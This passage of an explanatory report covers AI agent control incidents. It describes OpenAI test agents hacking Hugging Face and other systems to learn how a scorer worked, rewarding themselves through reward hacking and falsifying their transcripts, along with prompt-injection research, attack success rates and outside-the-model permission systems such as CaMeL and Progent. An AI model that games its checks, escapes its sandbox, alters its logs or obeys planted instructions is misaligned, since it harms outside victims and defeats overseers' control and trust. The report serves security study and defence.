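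The 70,000 messages and files were communication among agents and are counted separately. None of these numbers is a count of intrusions. By the definition used here, Hugging Face suffered one intrusion, and the agents also got into a few accounts and machines belonging to other people.

### Why the agents attacked

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer would check their work. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. But they had inferred from the published paper on ExploitGym that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They were trying to find records of other test runs at Hugging Face that would show how it worked. Hugging Face, by contrast, concluded that the agents were trying to steal the test solutions, and OpenAI also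 describes them as looking for solutions online.

The agents attacked another company to get around a check that OpenAI's version of the test did not include. They could have received full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

The outside investigators are better placed than Hugging Face to judge motive, because they could see the agents' reasoning as well as their actions. In both accounts, the agents were trying to cheat, but the difference in motive matters for prevention because keeping the answers somewhere safer would not have removed the motive that Wijk and colleagues describe.

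Agents seem to have started looking for ways to cheat because some tasks were impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets cannot be exploited in the intended way. That estimate is compatible with the 22% figure if agents sometimes got credit for using another method, which OpenAI's scoring would have allowed. Agents were also more likely to use the message board when they were allowed to work longer.

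The agents' training had encouraged this behaviour. OpenAI trains models partly by reinforcement learning, in which behaviour that earns a reward becomes more frequent. This can also reinforce reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing the task as intended. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It exploited a weakness in the test setup, copied the original and received the reward. OpenAI also reviewed the records of a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that agents probed systems outside their task more often as the run went on.

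The behaviour then spread through the message board. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% soon took part. Their written reasoning shows that they recognized the activity as outside their task and unethical. They joined anyway because they thought the results would be useful to the group, and they showed a general tendency to help other agents. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate through an official tool, and suspects that they carried the habit over to channels they were not allowed to use. At least one agent refused. In a passage quoted on the discussion page of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, it described another agent's activity as malicious and decided to stay out.

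Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved rather cautiously. The limited damage fits that account, but many agents also looked for ways to falsify the record of their own actions, so this does not look like an innocent mistake. About 7% of the transcripts contain altered entries, although all the alterations investigators noticed were small tests. The agents' reasoning indicates that they wanted to deceive the automated scorer rather than people.

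OpenAI has since repeated the test with the software and standing instructions it uses for ChatGPT, and reports that the tendency to attack infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold. If that is right, customers' agents are much less likely to behave this way. But the company ran the test itself and calls some of the results preliminary. It also plans to keep measuring what its models can do without safeguards, so the risk inside laboratories remains.

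The outside inquiry had limits too. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts, far more than they could read. They gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, and could not rule out that it misled them. OpenAI set the scope and could remove confidential details, though the investigators state that they marked any important removals. A commenter on the investigation's discussion page objected to these terms and called for the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after an accident.

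### Incidents at other laboratories

Between July and October, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases in which agents took unauthorized actions during training or testing. About half reached an outside party, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga.

Anthropic's best-known case had a simpler cause than OpenAI's. On 30 July, the company disclosed that Claude models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner, the machines were connected to the live internet, although the models had been told they were in an offline simulation. One model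 published a malicious software package, which a security vendor and 14 other systems installed.

These agents did not have to escape from anything, and their instructions said they could not reach any real organization. The case is therefore weaker evidence that models will knowingly exceed their limits than the OpenAI breach is, but it clearly shows that an operator failed to check its own setup.

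OpenAI's agents also breached the Medicare portal of Services Australia, the government agency that runs the country's public health insurance. TechRadar also lists US State Department forms among the affected systems. In October, India's computer emergency response team, CERT-In, named Indian organizations in connection with similar incidents.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar problem in its own hacking tests, in which 122 runs had live internet access. OpenAI treats that incident as separate from the Hugging Face breach. Wijk and colleagues cite the institute's report as evidence that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards. The behavior is therefore unlikely to be unique to one research model.

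The table compares the main cases. An asterisk marks a control that is inferred from the fact that the agent reached an outside party.

| Operator | Affected party | Control that was missing or failed | Who detected or disclosed it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its own software server, from 26 June | Separate access for each agent, and a rule for stopping the test | OpenAI's monitoring | 1 day to the first alarm, 9 days to the server's shutdown |
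| OpenAI | Hugging Face, from 11 July | Isolation from the internet | Hugging Face | 9 days until OpenAI linked its agents to the attack |
| OpenAI | Services Australia's Medicare portal | Limits on outside connections* | OpenAI notified Australia | 84 days |
| Anthropic | A security vendor and 14 other systems | Disconnection from the internet | Anthropic disclosed it | Up to about four months |
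| Anthropic | Philadelphia police, who received a made-up tip on 18 July | Limits on outside contact* | Anthropic disclosed it | 72 days |
| Google | The target of a breach by its Gemini model in May | Limits on outside connections* | Google confirmed it | About four months |

The delays are not strictly comparable because some run until the operator noticed the incident, and others until the operator told the victim or confirmed what had happened. The tip to the police may have been a control incident, but it was not an intrusion.

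Totals need even more care, because none of the three available figures is an estimate of intrusions. The Mitiga co-founder, whose company sells security services, estimates that there have been over 80 incidents, compared with about 30 disclosed. His estimate is his own tally of laboratory reports and documented cases. METR had documented 44 incidents by the summer, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, but METR's list includes agents that faked results or acted against their users' wishes without leaving their own systems.

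Rates are just as hard to interpret. One laboratory disclosed six incidents in 141,006 evaluations, or about one in 23,500. The figure comes from Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, which relays an article sponsored by the identity-security company BeyondTrust. In OpenAI's tests, 700 agents out of tens of thousands, or up to a few per cent, took part in a single attack. Agents that can communicate do not fail independently, so multiplying the number of tasks by an average failure rate could badly underestimate the worst case.

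### The ten practices of October 2026

On 16 October NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling control incidents, defined earlier as uninstructed breaches of an operator's limits. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that the agencies also define a "near-miss", an event that fell short of an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The failed escape of 8 May would probably count as a near-miss. By 26 June, when agents took over the server, OpenAI had a control incident, two weeks before anyone at Hugging Face was affected.

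The practices cover the stages of an incident in order, which are preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. For preparation, the agencies recommend least privilege and, where possible, single-use infrastructure. OpenAI's agents all used one server, and many of them had the same credential for it. A separate, disposable server for each test would have removed the place where they met. It might also have prevented part of the 19 July break-in, in which agents running on a different model found keys that earlier agents had left on the server and used them to regain administrator rights.

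The agencies also want a strict allowlist, which names the only addresses an agent may contact, with a monitored gateway handling the traffic. This would have helped most in Anthropic's case, because it would have confined the agents even though the test machines were online by mistake. It's less clear how much it would have helped OpenAI, which had already restricted its agents to a few routes and then lost control of the server that provided one of them. A gateway is also software that an agent can attack. OpenAI concludes that several independent controls should protect each point, so that one unknown flaw is not enough to let an agent through.

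To detect problems, operators should monitor the model, the scaffolding around it, the host machine and the network. Clubic's *Que faire si l'IA part en vrille ?* adds that the agencies advise using several monitoring models, ideally from different families, and keeping logs where the agents cannot change them. Better monitoring might have revealed the message board's importance sooner. OpenAI reports that the review system it offers to customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it checked. But monitoring had worked on 27 June, and OpenAI still let the test continue.

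A shutdown policy addresses that failure. The agencies recommend cutting off an agent automatically when an incident occurs and, in serious cases, also pausing similar tests and training. This rule would have stopped the test on 27 June without relying on the judgement of the staff on call. Of all the practices, it would probably have made the most difference at OpenAI, if the company had also used the pause to find out what the agents were doing.

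OpenAI paused some tests after the second alarm but restarted them too soon. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies recommend that, before restarting tests, operators confirm that monitoring, logging, allowlists and shutdown mechanisms all work, and have people and AI systems attack the controls. Operators should resume only if senior leaders accept the remaining risk. In July OpenAI had closed the flaw it knew about, but the agents found another within about a day. A trial attack on the repaired setup, in a place where an escape could do no harm, might have exposed the second flaw before the agents found it.

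The last practices are to meet legal duties to report, share details voluntarily with NIST and the NSA, and inform the public as early as feasible. Earlier notice would have helped Services Australia, which heard from OpenAI after 84 days. These practices would have made little difference to Hugging Face, which OpenAI informed on the day it discovered the connection, because an operator cannot report what its agents have done until it notices.

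These measures are mainly for containing agents and dealing with the consequences when containment fails. They do little about the cause that OpenAI identified in its own training, so a laboratory could follow all ten and still reward its models for cheating.

### Victims and the identity layer

In TechRadar, Mitiga's co-founder mainly objects that the practices were written for laboratories and offer nothing to the organizations that the agents break into. Hugging Face and Services Australia were not running the tests that harmed them. He advises potential victims to keep their own access logs and not to delete them too soon. An organization that deletes its logs after 60 days, and was notified as late as Australia was, would have none left from the day of the breach.

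He also points out that the monitoring advice covers the model, scaffolding, host and network but omits identity, meaning the accounts, permissions and tokens through which a deployed agent acts. The service that receives a request keeps records of their use, which the agent normally cannot edit. That is a strong reason to use these records as evidence, because agents in one test altered their own transcripts.

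The BeyondTrust expert whose article Lebanon24 relays takes nearly the opposite view, that identity is the strongest part of the guidance even though the word rarely appears. Both companies sell products in this area. Their claims conflict less than they seem to, because the guidance covers credentials when it discusses limiting access and responding to an incident, but has a gap in monitoring. ExecutiveGov notes that the guidance also refers to a separate report on protecting identity tokens. NIST's separate proposals on identity for agents cover some of the same ground.

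The BeyondTrust article also criticizes the rule that actions caused by prompt injection do not count as control incidents. Investigators rarely know at the start why an agent did something, but they can find out which credential it used. An organization that waited to learn the cause before choosing a response plan would lose time, so the first steps should be to stop the agent and cancel its access, whatever the cause.

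### Is "rogue" the right word?

Journalists often call these agents rogue. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), for example, refers to a "rogue AI incident". The word implies that the software turned against its operator, which can make the operator look like another victim. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) instead emphasizes OpenAI's monitoring and governance. Schneier asks why nobody has charged the company, a question of legal liability that the word "rogue" tends to obscure.

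There are good reasons to use the word in the OpenAI case. The agents had clear instructions to use one method, recognized that they were breaking those instructions, and tried to hide the violation from the scorer. This behavior differs from an ordinary software fault. The breach was also more than a configuration error, because the agents found new flaws after OpenAI had closed the old one.

The agents were persistently pursuing a high score, as OpenAI had trained them to do, and had not developed a purpose of their own opposed to the company's. OpenAI gave them impossible tasks, put them on a shared server, removed their safeguards and let a test continue after staff had seen it go wrong. "Rogue" describes how the agents behaved towards their instructions, not what led them to behave that way. The word fits Anthropic's case even less well, because those models had been told that they were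 working in a simulation.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as "misaligned" with their assigned tasks. The technical report attributes the actions to a rare combination of impossible tasks, long working times and messages from other agents. That combination may have been rare at the scale of the breach, but OpenAI's own records show each part of it in May, when agents with no hacking task tried to break out of their sandboxes because they could not open a file.

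## Hijacked agents: how the content an agent reads can turn its access against its owner

A hijacked agent follows an outsider's orders, unlike the agents that broke into Hugging Face, which acted without orders from anyone. The outsider's orders usually reach the agent in something it has to read for its job, such as an email, a file or a web page.

### Why a model mixes up data and instructions

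A model receives its operator's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, so developers train it to put the operator's instructions above anything it finds in a document. But this ordering, called an instruction hierarchy, is learned behavior that no separate program enforces.

An agent can't ignore every instruction in the documents it reads, because it often needs to follow some of them, such as directions for filling in a web form or installing software. It has to work out which instructions serve its user.

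Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, tested how well models detect injections. The team, partly from the AI search company Perplexity, built pairs of web pages that were identical except that one contained an injection. GPT-6 Astra, the best general-purpose model at this task, also flagged about 14 to 15% of the harmless pages. Someone whose browser agent rejected one harmless page in seven would probably turn the filter off.

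Recognizing an injection doesn't guarantee that a model will resist it. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection while doing a task, the same model had flagged the page as an attack when asked to classify it.

### From a document to a leak

Suppose Maya, the sales manager whose assistant books her meetings, now lets it read her company's shared drive. A supplier sends a quote, and she asks the assistant to compare it with last year's prices and reply with any questions. The delivery terms include a passage written for AI assistants, which claims that the supplier needs Maya's customer list to confirm the discount. The assistant treats this as part of its task, finds the list on the drive and attaches it to the reply. It then accurately tells Maya that it has compared the prices and written to the supplier, but doesn't mention that it sent the customer list.

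The leak required private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from an industry body, recommends considering a ban on agents having all three at once in higher-risk uses. Maya's assistant would have had no list to attach if it could not read the drive, and it would not have seen the passage if it could not open documents from outside the company. The brief also suggests allowing email only to approved recipients, but that would not have helped Maya, because the supplier would be on her approved list. She would also have needed a limit on what the assistant could send.

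An agent that can open links but not send email may still leak information, because a web address can carry data to whoever runs the site. Some developers therefore stop agents from automatically opening addresses that are not already publicly indexed. The three conditions don't have to arise in the same task. If an agent keeps a memory between tasks, an instruction it reads in one document can affect its work much later.

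An agent can also do harm without sending anything out. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a marketing email contains instructions for an assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The user could miss the deadline even though no data had left the mailbox. The three conditions therefore help identify the risk of data theft, but an agent that can delete files or approve payments needs other limits too.

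### The experiments of 2025

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes attempts to hijack an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the most resistant models at the time. The testers used AgentDojo, a set of simulated environments from ETH Zurich in which an agent encounters hostile text while doing an ordinary task. AgentDojo's strongest built-in attack succeeded 11% of the time.

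CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute then developed new attacks against this model using some of the tasks in a simulated office, and tested them on others. The best attack succeeded 81% of the time. The attacks also worked in simulated banking, travel and messaging environments that the testers had not used to develop them. The original 11% success rate mainly reflected the model's resistance to attacks that were already known.

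CAISI also found that how often the agent carried out an attacker's instructions varied widely by task. The agent often ran a harmful program when told to, which could give an attacker control of the user's computer. It rarely completed a longer sequence of stealing files, deleting the originals and sending a ransom note. An average success rate across such different tasks is a poor guide to the likely damage.

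A much larger test followed between 8 March and 6 April 2025, when almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models in 44 simulated deployments for a share of $171,800 in prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 made an agent break its rules. Attacks hidden in outside data succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. The paper calculates these rates per user session, which is probably why they are higher than the 3.4% obtained by dividing successes by attempts.

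Gray Swan, the security company that hosted the competition, held another in late 2025, limited to hidden instructions. Dziemian and colleagues report that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave the user an answer that concealed it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are lower than those from the spring, but the scenarios were different and the organizers counted attempts instead of sessions, so the difference does not prove that models had improved.

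Participants could see the whole conversation before the injection and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, advantages that real attackers often lack. The researchers therefore treat the success rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind. However, CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that participants hijacked every model at least once. The attacks that defeated Opus 4.5 also worked 44 to 81% of the time on each of the other models, so an attacker who gets past a strong model can reuse the method against many weaker ones.

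### Why 1% per attempt is a high rate

If an attack succeeds with probability *p* and the attacker makes *n* independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 1% per attempt, that chance is about 10% after 10 attempts, 50% after 69 and 63% after 100. Each attempt may take no more effort than sending an email.

Real attempts are not independent, because whatever stopped the first one often stops the next. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates from a Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks, which can be compared with the formula's predictions.

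| Attempts | Formula, starting from 1% | Formula, starting from 4.7% | Measured for Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 10% | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | 63% |

The formula is close at 10 attempts but greatly overestimates the attacker's success at 100, probably because some test cases are very hard to break. CAISI found a similar pattern when it repeated five malicious tasks 25 times each. The average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, whereas 25 independent attempts with a 57% chance each would almost certainly have succeeded at least once.

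An attacker can also send one message to each of many targets. If 10,000 agents each read one hostile email and 1% follow it, about 100 will be hijacked, whether or not the attempts are independent. Dziemian and colleagues make a similar point about organizations whose agents read thousands of outside items a day. Defenders can make retrying harder by blocking the sender, but only if they detect the failed attempts.

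### Has training solved the problem?

Developers reply that training has made their models much harder to hijack, and good evidence supports this. Google trained Gemini 2.5 to recognize and ignore injected instructions. SecurityWeek reports that in an email test, one kind of attack, which revises its text after each failure, succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5.

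Safeguards around the model help too. Anthropic measured an 8.0% attack success rate against Opus 4.5 in a browser without such safeguards, and 1.4% with improved ones.

The system card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, reports even lower rates. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the results on Gray Swan's benchmark of hidden instructions. Given 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% for its predecessor Opus 4.8, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. With one attempt, the rate for Opus 5 was 0.2%.

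The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. By a common statistical rule of thumb, zero successes in 129 independent trials is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, even if attackers develop no new methods.

Developers' own documents are hard to compare because they don't report the same tests. VentureBeat found in spring 2026 that Anthropic published injection tests for four uses of its model and showed the effect of repeated attempts. OpenAI published a single score, for connections to outside services tested against known attacks. Google's model card for the Gemini 3 series included no injection test.

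The measured rate of compromise also depends on how runs are scored. In the benchmark *INFUSE* (2026), 19.6% of attacked runs were compromised when judged by a language model, and 15.4% when judged by a set of fixed checks.

The more serious objection is that many tests reuse attacks that developers have had time to train against. Chen and colleagues tested seven models on 1,024 tasks with existing injections. The original injections succeeded in 0.5 to 4.0% of tasks. An automated attacker then rewrote each failed injection in response to what the agent had done, for up to 64 attempts in all. Success rose to 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and between 79 and 95% against the other five models.

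Many of these successes changed only the agent's answer to the user. When the attacker's goal was to alter something, such as a file or message, the success rate fell to 8% for Sonnet 5 and 29% for GPT-5.5. Those figures are more relevant to intrusions, although a false answer can also do damage. The researchers did not run this test on Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra.

In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, tested newer models in November. They report that fewer than 1% of the attacks collected in Gray Swan's competitions now succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They then had 16 attacking agents share notes and make up to 320 attempts in each of 100 new scenarios. Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant of the seven models tested, withstood the first 150 attempts in 87 scenarios,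 but withstood every attempt in only 66. Three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, each withstood every attempt in only one scenario.

The attacker's model greatly affected how often attacks succeeded. When the attacking agents ran on Google's smaller Flash models, Gemini 4 Argon resisted all 150 attempts in at least 99% of scenarios. It did so in about 97% of scenarios against agents running on Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3, and in 87% against agents running on Gemini 4 Argon itself. A developer's published rate can therefore go out of date when attackers get a better model, even if the defending model hasn't changed.

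These figures don't predict how often real attacks succeed. The researchers switched off Google's defences outside the model and gave the attackers harmless goals, such as making an agent that was booking a tutoring session record a health reading. They chose harmless goals to test whether the model would follow a planted instruction when its knowledge of what is dangerous couldn't help. A model might refuse a theft in the same situation. The attackers also learned the result of every attempt. A criminal could get similar feedback by practising on a copy of a commercial agent, but this would be harder with a company's private agent.

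In a smaller test, Kurakin and colleagues left the outside defences on, and their attacker still succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts. Without those defences, attacks on the same model had succeeded in 99 of 100 scenarios. The two tests used different scenarios, attackers and numbers of attempts, so the difference in success rates does not measure how much the defences helped.

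Training has made hijacking harder and more expensive, which was Google DeepMind's stated aim (2025), though the company also wrote that "no model is completely immune". According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. A low published hijacking rate is a good reason to choose one model over another, but it doesn't justify giving that model access to everything. Dziemian et al. and Kurakin et al. both conclude that deployers also need defences outside the model.

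### Live injections and the Drift thefts

People have already placed prompt injections where real agents will read them. Kurakin and colleagues mention researchers who hid instructions in their papers telling AI reviewers to give a favourable verdict. The researchers used the same method as in Maya's case, although they didn't break into a computer.

Chen and colleagues collected injections from about 1.09 million different web pages that a working browser agent had read between 1 September 2025 and 21 September 2026. Three language models judged that 58,036 of the pages, or 5.3%, contained an instruction meant to divert an agent from its task. An automated filter had already marked most of the pages as suspicious, so injections must be much rarer on the web as a whole. The figure counts attempts and doesn't show how many users lost data.

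The theft of data through Salesloft Drift in August 2025 did far more documented damage, although no one had to trick a model. Drift is an AI chat agent for sales and marketing that customers had connected to other services, including Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records. Drift held OAuth tokens for these connections. Some were refresh tokens, which let a program renew its access without anyone logging in again.

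Salesloft confirmed that attackers had been inside its development platform between March and June 2025 and had stolen the tokens, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*. An advisory from Google Threat Intelligence Group describes how the attackers used the tokens to export large volumes of data from customers' Salesforce accounts between 8 and 18 August. If they took the tokens by the end of June, the tokens still worked more than five weeks later. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations.

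The security company Wiz reports that the attackers also got into a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes through Drift's email connection. Google and Salesforce cut off the connections to Drift, and Google advised customers to treat every token linked to Drift as compromised (Decipher, *UNC6395 Expands Data Theft Campaign to Email OAuth Tokens*, 2025).

Better training against prompt injection would not have prevented these thefts, because the attackers used Drift's tokens without going through its model. Tokens that expired quickly, or that worked only from Drift's own machines, would have been much less useful to them. Those measures would do little for Maya, because her assistant leaks the customer list from its usual machine, with a valid token, during a task she gave it. She needs limits on what the assistant can read and send while it handles a stranger's document.

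Least privilege would help in both cases. A Drift token that could read only the few fields the chat agent needed would have limited what the thieves could export, and an assistant with access to only one price file could not have sent the supplier the customer list.

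## Permission systems that sit outside the model

Least privilege must be enforced, and a model that can mistake a supplier's text for an instruction is poorly suited to enforcing it. Permission systems outside the model use ordinary program code instead. When the model proposes an action, such as sending an email, the code first checks it against a written policy. If the policy doesn't allow the email, the code blocks it, regardless of the model's input or reasoning.

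Permission systems usually make this check at the tool call, the model's request to use a tool. Shi, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *Progent* that an agent can affect the outside world only through such calls. A call also has a fixed form, with a tool's name and a list of arguments such as recipient and subject, so a program can check it without interpreting free text. Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026) report in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* that products from Microsoft and Cisco already work this way, and that US and allied security agencies advise checking every call rather than only when an agent starts.

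### Prompts, second models and program code

The easiest alternative is to write the rules into the prompt. The model then has to interpret them, and Joshi and colleagues note that it may misread them or follow only some. Reminders help somewhat. In tests on AgentDojo, the set of simulated offices and banks described earlier, *PromptArmor* (2025) found that repeating the user's request cut the success rate of attacks from 54.5% to 29.9%.

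A second model can also act as a judge, inspecting text before the agent reads it or reviewing the actions the agent proposes. PromptArmor does the first, and no attack in the same tests succeeded when it used GPT-4.1 as the judge. But Shi and colleagues found that three specially trained detectors missed many attacks on AgentDojo and raised many false alarms. PromptArmor's perfect score was also against attacks that predate it. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, a survey of 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents, Michael and Roesner (2026) write that such judges remain vulnerable to attackers who adapt to them.

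Program code gives the same answer every time it checks the same call against the same policy, and no wording in an email can change that answer. The protection still depends on how good the policy is, and an attacker can influence which calls the model proposes and, in some systems, what the policy contains.

### CaMeL: plan first, read later

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), an extension proposed by a separate team, explains how CaMeL works. Suppose Maya tells her assistant to send meeting minutes to Bob, whose address appears in the minutes.

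1. A planning model reads Maya's request, but not the minutes. It writes a short program to open the minutes, find Bob's address and send him the file.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. To find the address, the interpreter gives the minutes to a second, "quarantined" model. This model has no tools and returns only the item requested, in this case an email address.
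4. The interpreter labels the address with its source and with who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy function examines the tool, its arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the call.

Suppose the minutes contain a planted instruction to send them to an outside address. The planning model never receives this instruction, so the attacker can't add a step to the program. The quarantined model does receive it and might return the outsider's address as Bob's. The plan would still be correct, but the file would go to the wrong person. Separating the two models doesn't prevent this, so CaMeL also needs the labels. A policy that forbids sending files to an address taken from an untrusted document would stop the email.

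The same policy would stop the email even if the address really were Bob's, because the label records where a value came from, not whether it is correct. Maya would have to approve the address or supply it from a trusted source. Such policies make CaMeL secure but leave more tasks unfinished.

Other researchers have run CaMeL's published code on AgentDojo to measure how much it hinders an agent's ordinary work. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports that none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded. With no attack under way, CaMeL completed 29 of 97 tasks (30%), while SecureClaw and Progent each completed 59 (61%). During attacks, CaMeL completed 31% of tasks and SecureClaw 57%. These results deserve some caution because they come from a rival, but *AutoDojo* (2026), which tested CaMeL with newer models, also found few successful attacks and reduced task completion. *ToolFence*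 (2026), which presents another competing system, reports that CaMeL was much slower than simple filters, partly because its models have to write longer programs.

Some of the lost tasks are easy to recover. CaMeL's planning model has to know what form a tool's output will take, because it writes the program before any tool has run. AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions leave this out. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, found that adding the missing descriptions was necessary for reasonable performance. The paper describes this as a modest job, done once for each set of tools. A test that omitted the descriptions would understate CaMeL's performance.

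Tasks that depend on unseen information are harder. If Maya tells the assistant to do whatever is on Alice's to-do list, the planning model can't write the program without reading the list. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which applies the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen, identifies this dependence as the main limit on what CaMeL can do securely. The planning model has to prepare for every situation that might come up, and their number grows quickly when a request is vague. Performance improved considerably when the system could try five plans, and the authors expect better reasoning models to improve it further without a change in the design.

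CaMeLoT addresses a different weakness. CaMeL detects a forbidden step only when it reaches that step. In one of CaMeLoT's examples, a security team's agent has to investigate an alert and then disconnect a computer, which requires another team's approval. If the plan contains no approval step, CaMeL could complete the investigation before the policy blocks the disconnection. CaMeLoT examines every path through the plan before any tool runs. It rejects a bad plan and shows the planning model a path that breaks the rule, so that the model can repair the plan. It simplifies loops to keep this analysis manageable, so it may reject some safe plans.

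### Progent: rules for each tool call

Progent doesn't change the agent's ordinary loop, so the model can work from a to-do list it has just opened. The model can also follow a planted instruction, and Progent is meant to block the resulting action.

Each rule in a Progent policy names a tool and allows or forbids calls to it with certain arguments. The code applies the forbidding rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows. By default, the agent then receives an error message and can try another way to finish the task.

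Writing a separate policy for every request would take people too long, so a language model writes the first one from the user's request alone. As the agent learns more, the model proposes changes to the policy. By then it may have read hostile text, so the 2026 revision of Progent checks every proposed change with a solver, a program that works out whether a logical statement can be true. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of all tool calls that the current policy *P* allows, and let *P*′ be the proposed policy. The solver tests whether

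*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

that is, whether the current policy already allows every call that the new one would allow. If so, the change can only remove permissions, and it takes effect automatically. Otherwise it would add at least one permission and needs approval, which may come from a person or from a setting chosen in advance. Between approvals, the set of allowed calls can shrink but never grow.

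This check answers part of an earlier criticism. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objected that Progent relied on a model to ignore malicious instructions when updating a policy. The solver now prevents a deceived model from adding permissions unnoticed, unless the user has set the system to approve everything. The paper's other objection, that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand, still applies.

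Shi and colleagues report that Progent reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% and on a second benchmark, ASB, from 70.3% to 3.9%, with little effect on ordinary tasks. They tested it with every added permission approved automatically, to imitate a careless user. On AgentDojo, the first policy without later changes reduced the rate to 2.5%, so most of the benefit there came from deciding what a task needed before the agent read anything hostile. Many of the remaining failures on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

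CaMeL offers stronger protection than Progent for tasks that someone can specify in advance, such as a fixed sequence of payments. Progent suits tasks that change along the way, but it lets the model that chooses the actions read untrusted text.

### Sending the minutes to Bob

Suppose now that Maya's assistant uses rules like Progent's, and that Bob's address is in the company directory. She asks it to send Tuesday's minutes to Bob, and a model turns her request into this policy:

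| Tool | Allowed when |
|---|---|
| Look up a contact | The name is Bob |
| Open a file | The file is Tuesday's minutes |
| Send an email | The recipient is in the company directory and the only attachment is Tuesday's minutes |
| Any other tool | Never |

The assistant looks up Bob's address. The model that maintains the policy then proposes to replace "in the company directory" with that one address. This change only removes permissions, so it takes effect without Maya's approval.

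Next, the assistant opens the minutes and finds the planted instruction to send them to an outside address. It treats the instruction as part of the task and proposes the email. The code blocks the call because the recipient's address doesn't match Bob's. If the instruction also deceives the model that maintains the policy, that model may propose adding the outside address. The solver detects the added permission, and Maya receives a request to approve it. She refuses, and the assistant sends the minutes to Bob as she asked.

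A different planted instruction could get through, such as one telling the assistant to say in the covering message that a supplier has a new bank account, and to give the number. The email goes to Bob with the right attachment, and the policy sets no conditions on the message, so the code allows it and Bob may then pay a thief. Maya's company could restrict covering messages to a standard sentence, but then the assistant could no longer write useful messages.

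CaMeL would handle this case somewhat better, because its planning model could write the covering message without reading the minutes. But Bob would still receive the minutes, including any false statement the attacker had put in them.

### Eight months on cloud infrastructure

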